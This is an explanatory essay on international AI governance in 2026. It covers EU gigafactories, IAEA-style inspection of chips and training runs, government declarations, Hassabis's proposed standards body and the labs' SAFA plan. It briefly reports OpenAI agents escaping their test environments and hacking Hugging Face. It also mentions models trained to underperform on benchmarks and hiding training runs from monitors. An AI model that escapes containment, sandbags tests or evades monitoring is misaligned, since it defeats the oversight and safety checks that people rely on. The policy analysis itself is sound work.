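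None of the gigafactories exists yet. According to european.cloud (2026), eighteen member states had joined the purchase by the summer. At that point, bids were due on 12 November and the EU expected to choose winners in early 2027. On 5 November the organisers extended the deadline, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists closing dates of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. The Commission wants the sites to be running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Hassabis has forecast AGI within four years, and less than two of those years would remain by then.

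Neither EU programme has the stated goal of building AGI, though a user could train a frontier model in a gigafactory, and perhaps one day a system that counts as AGI. The American and Chinese governments are not partners in either programme, but American companies take part as suppliers and donors. Europe is trying to become less dependent on American AI, but it will have to buy most of the chips from American companies, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with the chipmakers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

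Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for the United States to acquire AGI first.

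## Could an IAEA for AI work, and have governments moved towards one?

An international inspectorate for AI could probably count the chips in large data centres and estimate how much training was done on them. Tracking a finished model would be much harder, because it is a file that people can copy. Governments have not created such an inspectorate. Since 2023 they have agreed on testing plans, common standards and a channel for discussing incidents, but none of these lets a foreign inspector into a frontier lab.

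An inspectorate would be less disruptive than a CERN for AGI, because Google, OpenAI and their rivals could keep building their own models. But it would need access to things that companies and governments prefer to hide, and somebody would have to act on what it found. The IAEA's history shows that getting access and acting on the findings are separate problems.

### How the IAEA caught North Korea

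The IAEA's dealings with North Korea went through every step of the safeguards system, starting with a declaration. North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and the next month its government gave the agency a list of its nuclear sites and material, including about 90 grams of plutonium it had separated from reactor fuel.

Inspectors check the accounts of nuclear material by taking the opening stock, adding what has arrived, subtracting what has left and comparing the result with what they can measure on site. They judge any gap against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which they can no longer rule out that somebody could make a bomb.

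| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

For separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, the agency aims to notice a loss of this size within about a month.

North Korea had declared only about 1% of a significant quantity of plutonium, but the IAEA's analysis of samples from the site did not match the declaration. North Korea seemed to have separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and inspectors could not tell whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

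In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. On 1 April the agency's board found that North Korea had broken its agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council. In May the Council passed a resolution calling on North Korea to comply, but set no penalty if it did not.

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its main nuclear site. The IAEA sealed equipment there and installed cameras so it would know if work restarted while its inspectors were away. In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It tested a bomb less than four years later.

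Critics of an IAEA for AI sometimes say that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that most assessments find it remarkably successful at agreeing safeguards and detecting breaches. North Korea's case fits both views, because inspectors found the problem within a year but nobody managed to fix it. An agency for AI might be weaker still, because the United States and China could each use their Security Council veto to block action against their own labs.

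### The same steps for a training run

| Step | Nuclear material | Large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The state lists its sites and stocks | The company reports the planned run and the data centre |
| Accounting | Kilograms received, shipped and in stock | Chips owned and computing time used |
| Seals and cameras | Show whether anyone has moved material or restarted equipment | Chip registry, tamper-resistant chips, remote checks |
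| Inspection | Measure stocks and take samples | Check some of the chips and test the model |
| Report | IAEA board, then the Security Council | No existing body; exporters could cut off the supply of chips |

The closest equivalent to a significant quantity is a threshold for the number of computing operations used in training. Belfield uses 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 100 trillion trillion. A 2023 US presidential order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above the same threshold. Belfield proposes that companies tell their government before such a run and eventually submit an assessment of its risks. An international agency would make the national rules consistent and check that countries applied them.

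Accounting for AI chips would differ from accounting for nuclear material. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Chips carry out the computation, so an inspector who knew where every chip was would still need to know what each had been used for.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second. Training one model on all of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days. A company could try to hide such a run by spreading it over a year, using about 8% of the centre's capacity. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 92% of the chips' time to be sure they hadn't missed one. That sounds feasible, but the share they could leave unaccounted for would shrink as training became more efficient.

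Several proposals would do for AI chips what the IAEA's seals and cameras do for nuclear material. Each advanced chip could have a unique number in a registry, which Belfield thinks could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft. An auditor could also send randomly chosen chips a mathematical problem and time the answers, since a chip busy with a secret training run might answer late. The same method can help detect smuggling, because a signal takes longer to come back from a chip that is farther away than its owner claims.

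These checks would reveal little about what a company was computing, which should make them easier for the company to accept. But inspectors would need records or further tests to tell whether a busy chip was training a frontier model, forecasting the weather or answering customers' questions.

Inspectors could visit data centres to check that nobody had tampered with the chips. Belfield suggests that they look only at randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest centres. Samples exposed North Korea because nuclear work leaves physical traces that a laboratory can analyse. AI inspectors would have no equivalent, because the evidence of a training run is mostly in records that the developer controls. Chips are also harder to detect at a border than nuclear material because they are not radioactive.

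In 2024 Sastry and colleagues judged that existing techniques for monitoring what chips were computing were probably too intrusive for use between countries. They also warned that even counting a company's chips on site might expose other secrets. They wanted trials like the American and Soviet seismic tests of 1988 before anyone relied on these methods.

### Chips stay put, but models do not

The case for monitoring chips is that they are much easier to find than AI's other inputs. Belfield, who co-wrote the paper with Sastry, estimates that only about one in 400,000 chips is among the most advanced AI chips. Some steps in making them depend on a single company. By comparison, each of the nuclear-related products that the main group of exporting countries controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

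Frontier training also needs a lot of electricity. Belfield expected that, if growth continued at its recent pace, the largest training run of 2030 would need about five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. A government could hardly hide a building that used so much power from satellites.

A trained model is much easier to hide than the data centre that produced it. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which is why leaked designs have not been enough to spread nuclear weapons. Copying a model's weights, however, gives someone the finished product. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a person with moderate expertise could use the copy without owning a large data centre. Sastry and colleagues call the release of weights a significant threat to any system of control based on chips.

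The threshold would also have to keep falling, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, is as dangerous now as it was in 1992. At the rate that Ho and colleagues cited, about tenfold every two years, the hidden run in the example above would fall from 8% of the data centre's annual capacity to less than 1% in two years and less than 0.1% in four. The developer could then use a much smaller building instead.

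An agency could lower its threshold to keep up, but it would then have to monitor more and more companies, most of them doing nothing dangerous. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on computing power can mostly affect when and to whom a capability spreads, rather than whether it spreads. They argue that society should use the extra time to build defences. Delaying the spread is a reasonable aim for an inspectorate, though much more modest than the IAEA's, and its value would depend on governments using the time well.

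Some dangerous models need little computing power from the start. A specialised system for designing biological molecules might never come near the threshold, so governments would need some other way to control it.

### Who would agree to inspections?

The IAEA's inspections rest on a bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Five countries could keep their nuclear weapons but promised to work towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire any and to accept inspections, and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. If an AI treaty copied this bargain, the United States and China would be the obvious candidates for exemption from required inspections, but they have most of the labs that an inspectorate would want to see.

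*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them argues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. The NPT became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. On this view, a treaty on AI is unlikely until the major powers believe restraint is in their own interest.

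Belfield proposes pairing the agency with a "Secure Chips Agreement". Its members would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced AI chips to any country that did not follow the agency's rules, much as Article III of the NPT requires inspections of the nuclear material and equipment that its members export to countries without nuclear weapons. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not buy a stockpile and then leave. The agreement would need only a handful of members at first, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the key steps in making the chips.

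This would give the agency an advantage over the IAEA, a penalty it could use without the Security Council. But like the trade penalties in the 2023 institutions paper, it would have little effect on the United States, which could hardly threaten to cut itself off. Belfield thinks China would probably stay out, at least initially. The agency would then begin with the United States and its allies, and would include American labs but not Chinese ones.

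Belfield admits that countries might resent the agreement for dividing the world into those allowed to have powerful AI and those that aren't. Some already worry about this. At the UN in September 2026, Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier AI but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*).

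Secrecy is another obstacle, since a state may also use its AI data centres for military or intelligence work. The Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory for much of the Cold War. The superpowers still agreed on arms limits in the early 1970s, because each could check on the other with satellites and other intelligence. Governments could count large data centres in the same way, though satellites can't show what the chips are doing.

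Private ownership would complicate inspections but not rule them out. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies would have the same fear, probably with better reason, since an idea for training a model can be worth billions and be described on a single page. But the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already inspects commercial chemical plants. An AI agency could sign agreements with governments, which would then require companies to admit inspectors.

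Researchers disagree about how well AI could be monitored. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear arms control and argues that the problems with AI could become no worse than those nuclear inspectors have handled, if governments focus on physical things such as chips and develop methods for checking in advance. Other researchers in the review doubt that anyone could monitor software well enough, or think AI will change too fast for an agency to keep up.

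Hatz defends the comparison with nuclear weapons on different grounds, arguing that it is useful even where it fails because we can learn from working out why a nuclear policy would not suit AI. This is a good defence of the research, but it gives governments no reason to think that an agency would work.

The comparison also leaves out the risks from labs' internal use of AI models, which have become more pressing. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The UN's scientific panel described the incident, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). An agency that counted chips would not have prevented this, and one that tested models just before release might have tested them too late. Inspectors would need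 to know how labs use their models before release, and the IAEA's methods offer little help with that.

### What have governments agreed to?

None of the arrangements in this table gives an international body the power to inspect.

| Initiative | United States | China | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing plan, 2023 | Yes | No | National governments help to test models |
| Network of safety institutes, 2024 | Yes | No | Joint research and testing methods |
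| Paris summit statement, 2025 | No | Yes | General principles |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed in 2025 | No | Yes | Cooperation and shared rules |
| Call for control of frontier AI, September 2026 | No | No | A request to explore a new institution |
| US-China channel, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Communication about AI incidents |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | No | No | Standards, evaluation and incident reporting |

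In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Soon afterwards, British newspapers reported that he wanted London to host an international AI body modelled on the IAEA and would raise the idea with President Biden.

At Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park that November, governments and companies instead agreed on a plan to test frontier models before and after release, with governments involved in tests for the most serious harms, the UK government announced on the final day. In an accompanying statement, governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", under local law. The United States would therefore oversee testing at American labs, whereas an IAEA for AI would send inspectors from outside the country.

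The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, co-chaired by Google's James Manyika, also considered an agency, but decided in its final report of September 2024 not to recommend one yet. It thought governments might need an institution with powers to verify compliance and enforce rules if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Instead, it recommended a scientific panel, which now exists, and a small AI office within the UN.

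### From safety to measurement

Belfield hoped that an inspectorate could grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes. According to him, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form the network in a declaration at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The countries included the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China. If the institutes agreed on the best way to test for a danger and their governments wrote it into national rules, it would in effect become an international standard. The institutes could later check that companies followed it, and finally try out inspections of data centres.

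The IAEA also started gradually. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it did not agree its model for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s, well over a decade after its founding. If Hassabis is right that AGI could arrive within four years, an AI agency might not have that long.

The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain had already renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The names matter less than what the staff do, and an inspectorate would need better measurement. But the network is roughly what its new name describes, a group of laboratories comparing their methods, and it cannot demand access to models or data centres.

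### The United States says no

The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons, to sign the Paris summit statement of February 2025, which China signed. The American vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech at the summit to warn against excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security. The statement did not include a proposal for an inspectorate, so neither country was rejecting one.

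American opposition has since become more explicit. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told governments to see AI mainly as an opportunity and promoted partnerships between free-market economies. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that the administration rejected what it called efforts to create a global framework for AI.

On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Altman and Amodei, who both head American AI labs, asked for international checks. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei went further and proposed systems that would let states assess and verify the capabilities of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).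 The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected the idea, saying that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure", as quoted by Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*.

Kratsios did not object to all international talks. In the same week, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with a dialogue on AI to follow in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The agreement may prove more useful than another declaration because the two governments with the most advanced labs would both take part, although each would still learn only what the other chose to tell it.

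### China's alternative

China has been more welcoming of international oversight, provided it takes place within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. It would coordinate rules and help developing countries share in AI, but the proposal included no inspectors.

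China gives up little by taking its position while the United States opposes any global body. An offer to let foreign inspectors visit a Chinese data centre, even as a trial, would be much stronger evidence of China's intentions.

### Would 21 countries be enough?

The clearest move towards an inspectorate came in September 2026, when signatories headed by the leaders of Norway and Finland asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The institution would set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI passed agreed thresholds. The signatories also wanted mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks.

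Twenty countries and the European Commission had signed by 21 September, and the number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. The United Arab Emirates also signed, although Belfield had named it as a country that might resent limits on its chip access. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

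Stanciuc says the proposed institution would "verify compliance". The original wording, "enable verification", is weaker, since a body could do that by publishing methods for national inspectors to use. The signatories also promised only to explore the idea. The proposal is still much closer to an IAEA for AI than anything governments agreed at Bletchley, and it came from heads of government rather than researchers.

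The European Commission is the only signatory with comparable powers of its own across several countries. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate general-purpose models on the European market and request access to them, including models from American companies. This is closer to inspection than anything the safety institutes can do, but the Commission has no authority over a model that a company never offers in Europe.

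France, Britain, Japan and six other countries signed a further declaration in Paris on 9 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, but Google did not. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They also committed to having ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, which at least addresses the kind of incident OpenAI had in July. National authorities would oversee compliance. The signatories agreed to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help, but did not take up September's idea of a new institution.

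Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed to share methods for testing AI and to talk more about international governance. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the agreement creates no legal rights or obligations.

Britain will have another chance to seek a deal in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that he wanted the group to work towards a single set of global standards for safe AI. The G20 includes the United States and China, which makes it a better place to seek a deal than Paris was. But it works by consensus, so the American government could block an inspectorate there without a veto.

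## What did Hassabis propose in July 2026, and what came of it?

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis called on the United States to create a body that would test the most powerful AI models before companies release them. AI companies would pay for most of it, and the federal government would supervise it. He based the proposal on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. The White House drafted an order to create something similar, but the draft stalled. By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body of their own, without government oversight.

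### A confused spring in Washington

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because it feared hackers could use it to attack critical infrastructure. The Trump administration then drafted an order under which companies could volunteer new models for government vetting. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they supported it, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). But Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the investor David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, led a last-minute push against it.

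Trump issued an order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" at the start of June (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). By then, an earlier plan for a compulsory 90-day review of new models had become a voluntary 30-day review, according to The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*.

Less than two weeks later, on 12 June, the government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Quartz, 2026), which showed that it could still stop a release. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return, with no established procedure to follow. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. In October the legal site Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice.

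Hassabis told Axios that the crackdown was "a bit of a wake-up call". The crackdown also gave the labs a commercial reason to want a regulator, because a company that has passed a known test has less to fear from a sudden order.

The heads of the leading labs met Trump and other leaders over lunch at the G7 summit in France on 17 June, five days after the export order. Axios' *New global order* (2026) quotes Hassabis telling them that the world needed "a U.S.-led standards body", ideally in close cooperation with "the international democratic community". He acknowledged that everyone had been talking about such a body. Amodei urged the democracies to "resist the temptation to splinter". Altman wanted an international forum to set standards for testing. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that the executives and leaders discussed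 how to create one.

Three members of Trump's cabinet, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney was open to American leadership, but Quartz reported that nothing concrete came of the lunch.

PYMNTS, a financial news site, called the proposed coalition "a kind of NATO for AI" because it would leave out China. Hassabis was less exclusive in his essay four weeks later. He still wanted the United States to go first, but hoped the wider "international community" would then reach a consensus.

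### How would a model get to market?

The standards body would first decide which models to test by choosing benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and setting threshold scores on them. A model that reached the thresholds would be "Frontier-class" and its developer a "Frontier Lab". The rule could apply to models from any country, whether their weights were public or private, but less capable models from start-ups or universities would be exempt.

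Most of the inspection proposals discussed earlier rely on the amount of computing power used in training. A benchmark has the advantage that a developer can't avoid it just by training an equally capable model with less computing power. But somebody has to run the benchmark before anyone knows whether the rules cover the model, and a developer who wanted to escape the rules could train the model to do badly on the benchmark.

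Frontier labs would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The June order sets the same period, so the first stage would mostly move an existing arrangement into a permanent body. That body would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs on national security tests. These would check, for instance, whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether an AI agent tried to deceive people or get round its safeguards.

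Hassabis also wants the body to check that labs put a digital watermark on AI-generated images and that their models produce a readable record of their reasoning. Labs would be expected to publish technical details, protect their computers, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.

The labs would help write the first tests, but Hassabis wants the body to develop "held-out" tests of its own, which it would keep secret. Otherwise a developer might train a model on the questions, perhaps by accident, and raise its score without making it safer. The body would replace outdated tests, perhaps every three months at first.

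Once the process proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass the tests before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis writes that this requirement could follow "quickly", but he does not say who would judge whether the tests were good enough. A private body cannot ban a product on its own, so the requirement would presumably need a law or an existing federal power.

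If the dangers became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs. This part of the plan best answers the prisoners' dilemma Hassabis had described at Stanford, because each lab could slow down knowing that the others were doing the same. A slowdown might also cover models that labs are still using only internally. But Hassabis mentions it in only part of a sentence, and does not explain who would order a slowdown, how long it would last or what would happen to a lab that carried on.

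The moving threshold could also exempt dangerous models. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities. If the threshold rises with the frontier, an open model released in 2028 could match the best models of 2026 and still be exempt. The body could solve this by keeping a fixed limit for the most dangerous abilities, but the essay does not include one.

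### More answers than in 2023

Hassabis left most of the questions on the design checklist unanswered in his 2023 proposals. He answered all of them, at least in part, in his July 2026 essay and the accompanying Axios interview.

| Question | Hassabis's answer in July 2026 | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| Members | A board with a majority of independent experts, plus industry, government and open-source representatives | Who appoints them; whether other countries get seats |
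| Mandate | Set standards for frontier models and test them | How far it covers models that labs use internally |
| Powers | Voluntary reviews, then a compulsory pass for the US market; coordinating a slowdown | Who decides to move to each stage |
| Funding | Mostly from industry | The amount, and each company's share |
| Access to models | Up to 30 days before release | Whether testers get the weights |
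| Start date | "Before year-end" | When passing becomes compulsory |
| Consequence of refusal | None at first; later, no release in the United States | How to stop Americans downloading a model that failed |

Hassabis also said industry should pay for the body because it would need "substantial" funding to hire excellent engineers and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests. Government salaries make it difficult to hire such engineers, and the computing could become very expensive if testers have to run thousands of AI agents at once to find out what they do together.

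The essay does not settle whether testers would get the model weights. Having them would allow more thorough testing but increase the risk of leaks, a trade-off that the 2023 institutions paper had already discussed.

### Why FINRA?

FINRA is a private body funded by more than 3,000 member firms, whose representatives sit on its board. It answers to the SEC. American law requires nearly all stockbrokers who deal with the public to join. The industry therefore funds and staffs its own regulator, but the government can step in if FINRA is too lenient.

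The arrangement suits a fast-changing field because a private body can hire specialists and rewrite its tests without waiting for Congress. Hassabis would also give a majority of board seats to independent experts, such as winners of the Turing Award, computer science's top prize.

However, FINRA has little to do with approving new investment products, as The Next Web notes, citing Politico. It mainly supervises the firms and people who sell them. Hassabis wants his proposed body to examine a new product before anyone can buy it, more like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does for aircraft. His proposal makes sense as a body with FINRA's structure and the FAA's job, but FINRA's record is then little evidence of how well the body would do that job.

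An AI standards body would also have far fewer members than FINRA. If 3,000 firms paid equally, each would provide about 0.03% of FINRA's budget, and a threat by one of them to leave would hardly matter. Three frontier labs paying equally would each provide a third of the standards body's budget, so a lab whose model had just failed could do a lot of damage by withholding its money, unless the law required it to pay.

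### What happened to the IPCC, CERN and the IAEA?

Of the three institutions, the standards body is closest to the IAEA. It also resembles the Kitemark tests that Hassabis imagined in 2023. It is a little like the IPCC, because independent scientists would help decide what counts as dangerous. However, they would judge particular AI models rather than assess the research as a whole.

In July 2026 Hassabis no longer proposed the CERN for AGI he had talked about at Davos and Stanford. Under his new proposal, Google, OpenAI and the others would keep building AGI separately and in competition. He writes about "bringing the best minds together" on the technical challenges, but he does not propose a laboratory for the standards body where they could work together.

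Other countries would also no longer be founders. CERN and the IAEA belong to their member states, whereas the American government would supervise this body and American law would eventually enforce its decisions. Hassabis hopes it will be "a strong starting point" for shared international standards. He does not explain how the standards would spread, but the size of the American market might help. A French or Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to pass the American tests, and its own government might then accept the results instead of running separate tests.

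That route would be much faster than a treaty, but other governments would be adopting rules they had no vote on. Some clearly want more, since the 21 countries that issued a joint statement in September asked for an international institution.

Hassabis apparently still used his old IAEA comparison in private. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that he had likened the proposed body to the agency when talking to others in the industry, according to *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The newspaper's sources were unnamed, and the Chinese account does not quote his words. He may have meant only that outsiders would check a dangerous technology against common rules. The comparison is misleading for the July plan, because the IAEA answers to many governments rather than one, but it is a more plausible description of what he hoped the body would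 become.

Altman made the same comparison publicly in an article in early July, pointing to aviation rules and international financial standards as well as the IAEA. He wrote that a new body could guard against the "commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that his forum would certify countries as well as companies, and would use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. Altman's plan is therefore more international than Hassabis's, which is easier to start because it needs only one government.

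### How did Washington react?

Hassabis spent months before July briefing the administration, the heads of other labs and European officials. 凤凰网科技, citing the Journal, reported that in early summer he discussed parts of the plan with Bessent and with Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's senior technology advisers. Hassabis told Axios that "the noises I've been hearing are very positive" and that the other main lab leaders agreed with him at a high level.

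Outsiders also thought the plan had a good chance. A week after the essay, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (Kahn, 2026) described growing support for an AI self-regulator. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom had held senior government AI posts, titled a commentary *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

In the first week of August, the main AI companies met government officials to try to clear up confusion about the existing rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration kept its rulebook private and that smaller labs complained. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. Labs cannot prepare for rules they don't know, which is a reasonable argument for a standards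 body that publishes its methods, even if it keeps the test questions secret.

Companies that would gain less from the plan opposed it. Zuckerberg spoke to Trump by phone in the week of 17 August. A senior White House official told Politico that Zuckerberg opposed the proposed regulator. The Next Web reports that, according to another person, Trump made the call and Zuckerberg did not ask him to change his position, only to appoint people who shared the president's light-touch approach. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, makes the stronger claim that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea.

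Zuckerberg argued publicly that delaying a model's release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China. A month matters in this field, but the delay would be shorter if the labs gave testers a model while finishing their own checks. Zuckerberg also has not shown how much of its lead America would lose in a month.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposed new rules. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), in September he called predictions of disaster "irresponsible" and "not grounded on science", while Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies in the race, so a coordinated slowdown could cost it a lot of money. That is a reason not to treat Huang as a neutral judge of the risks, though he may still be right about them.

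Sacks proposed a weaker system, modelled on the voluntary film ratings run by Hollywood's Motion Picture Association. He called Hassabis's idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences, and said that Musk supported the film-ratings approach. Sacks argues that the film industry kept the government out by setting its own standards. But film ratings mainly inform parents about content, and rating a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not protect anyone from a person who ignored the rating.

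The White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but *The Information* reported on 24 September that it had stalled. Two accounts of that story stress different reasons. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, points to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration. Both could easily be true, since Zuckerberg and Huang could each speak to the president directly.

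Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more, according to 李.

### SAFA, a standards body without the government

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a standards body before Amodei called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

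SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and decide who is qualified to audit a lab. It would also turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. This could be quite useful, because it is easier for an auditor to check whether a lab ran a named test on a named version of a model than whether it tested "thoroughly".

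The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this work. 李 reports that some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to cover everything and wanted SAFA to add more tests. If both tested models, they would have to decide what happens when they disagree.

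The group discussed people with experience of government and of AI safety for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, and Beth Barnes, founder of the testing organisation METR. The group had not approached everyone on its list, but the labs reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026, about the chief executive's job (the Chinese financial site 金融界, *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*, 2026). Choosing him might help SAFA win government support later.

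Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments. SAFA would set its own benchmarks for deciding whom to assess, so it could include them later if their models became capable enough.

SAFA keeps the industry funding and technical standards of the FINRA model but has no equivalent of the SEC. Stan notes that the plan set out no enforcement powers. Without them, a lab that failed could release its model anyway and perhaps leave the organisation. Its rivals could refuse to work with it or publicly criticise it, which might hurt its sales to cautious customers, but they could not keep the model off the market.

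Losing the federal supervisor also makes a coordinated slowdown harder under competition law, because it is harder for the labs to argue that they are slowing down for safety and not to keep prices high. Their lawyers would probably tell them to be careful.

SAFA appears not to have launched by 5 December 2026, although the labs have until early 2027 to meet their target. Hassabis's own goal of having a standards body operating before the end of 2026 now looks difficult to meet.

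Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded the Frontier Model Forum to work on safety and common standards. SAFA is supposed to be better able to get things done. According to 李, a sceptic who had been involved with the Forum told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes create a new organisation to answer public concern. A good test of that criticism will be whether SAFA ever publishes a result that one of its founders would rather have kept quiet.

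### Can the labs regulate themselves?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times quotes his complaint about safety rules, which concerns "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect, rather than the rules themselves.

He warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator. The largest labs could write tests that they pass easily but that take a smaller rival months of work. Axios points out that the largest labs already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complicated certification process. They could also judge each other's models too leniently, because each knows that the others will soon be judging its next model.

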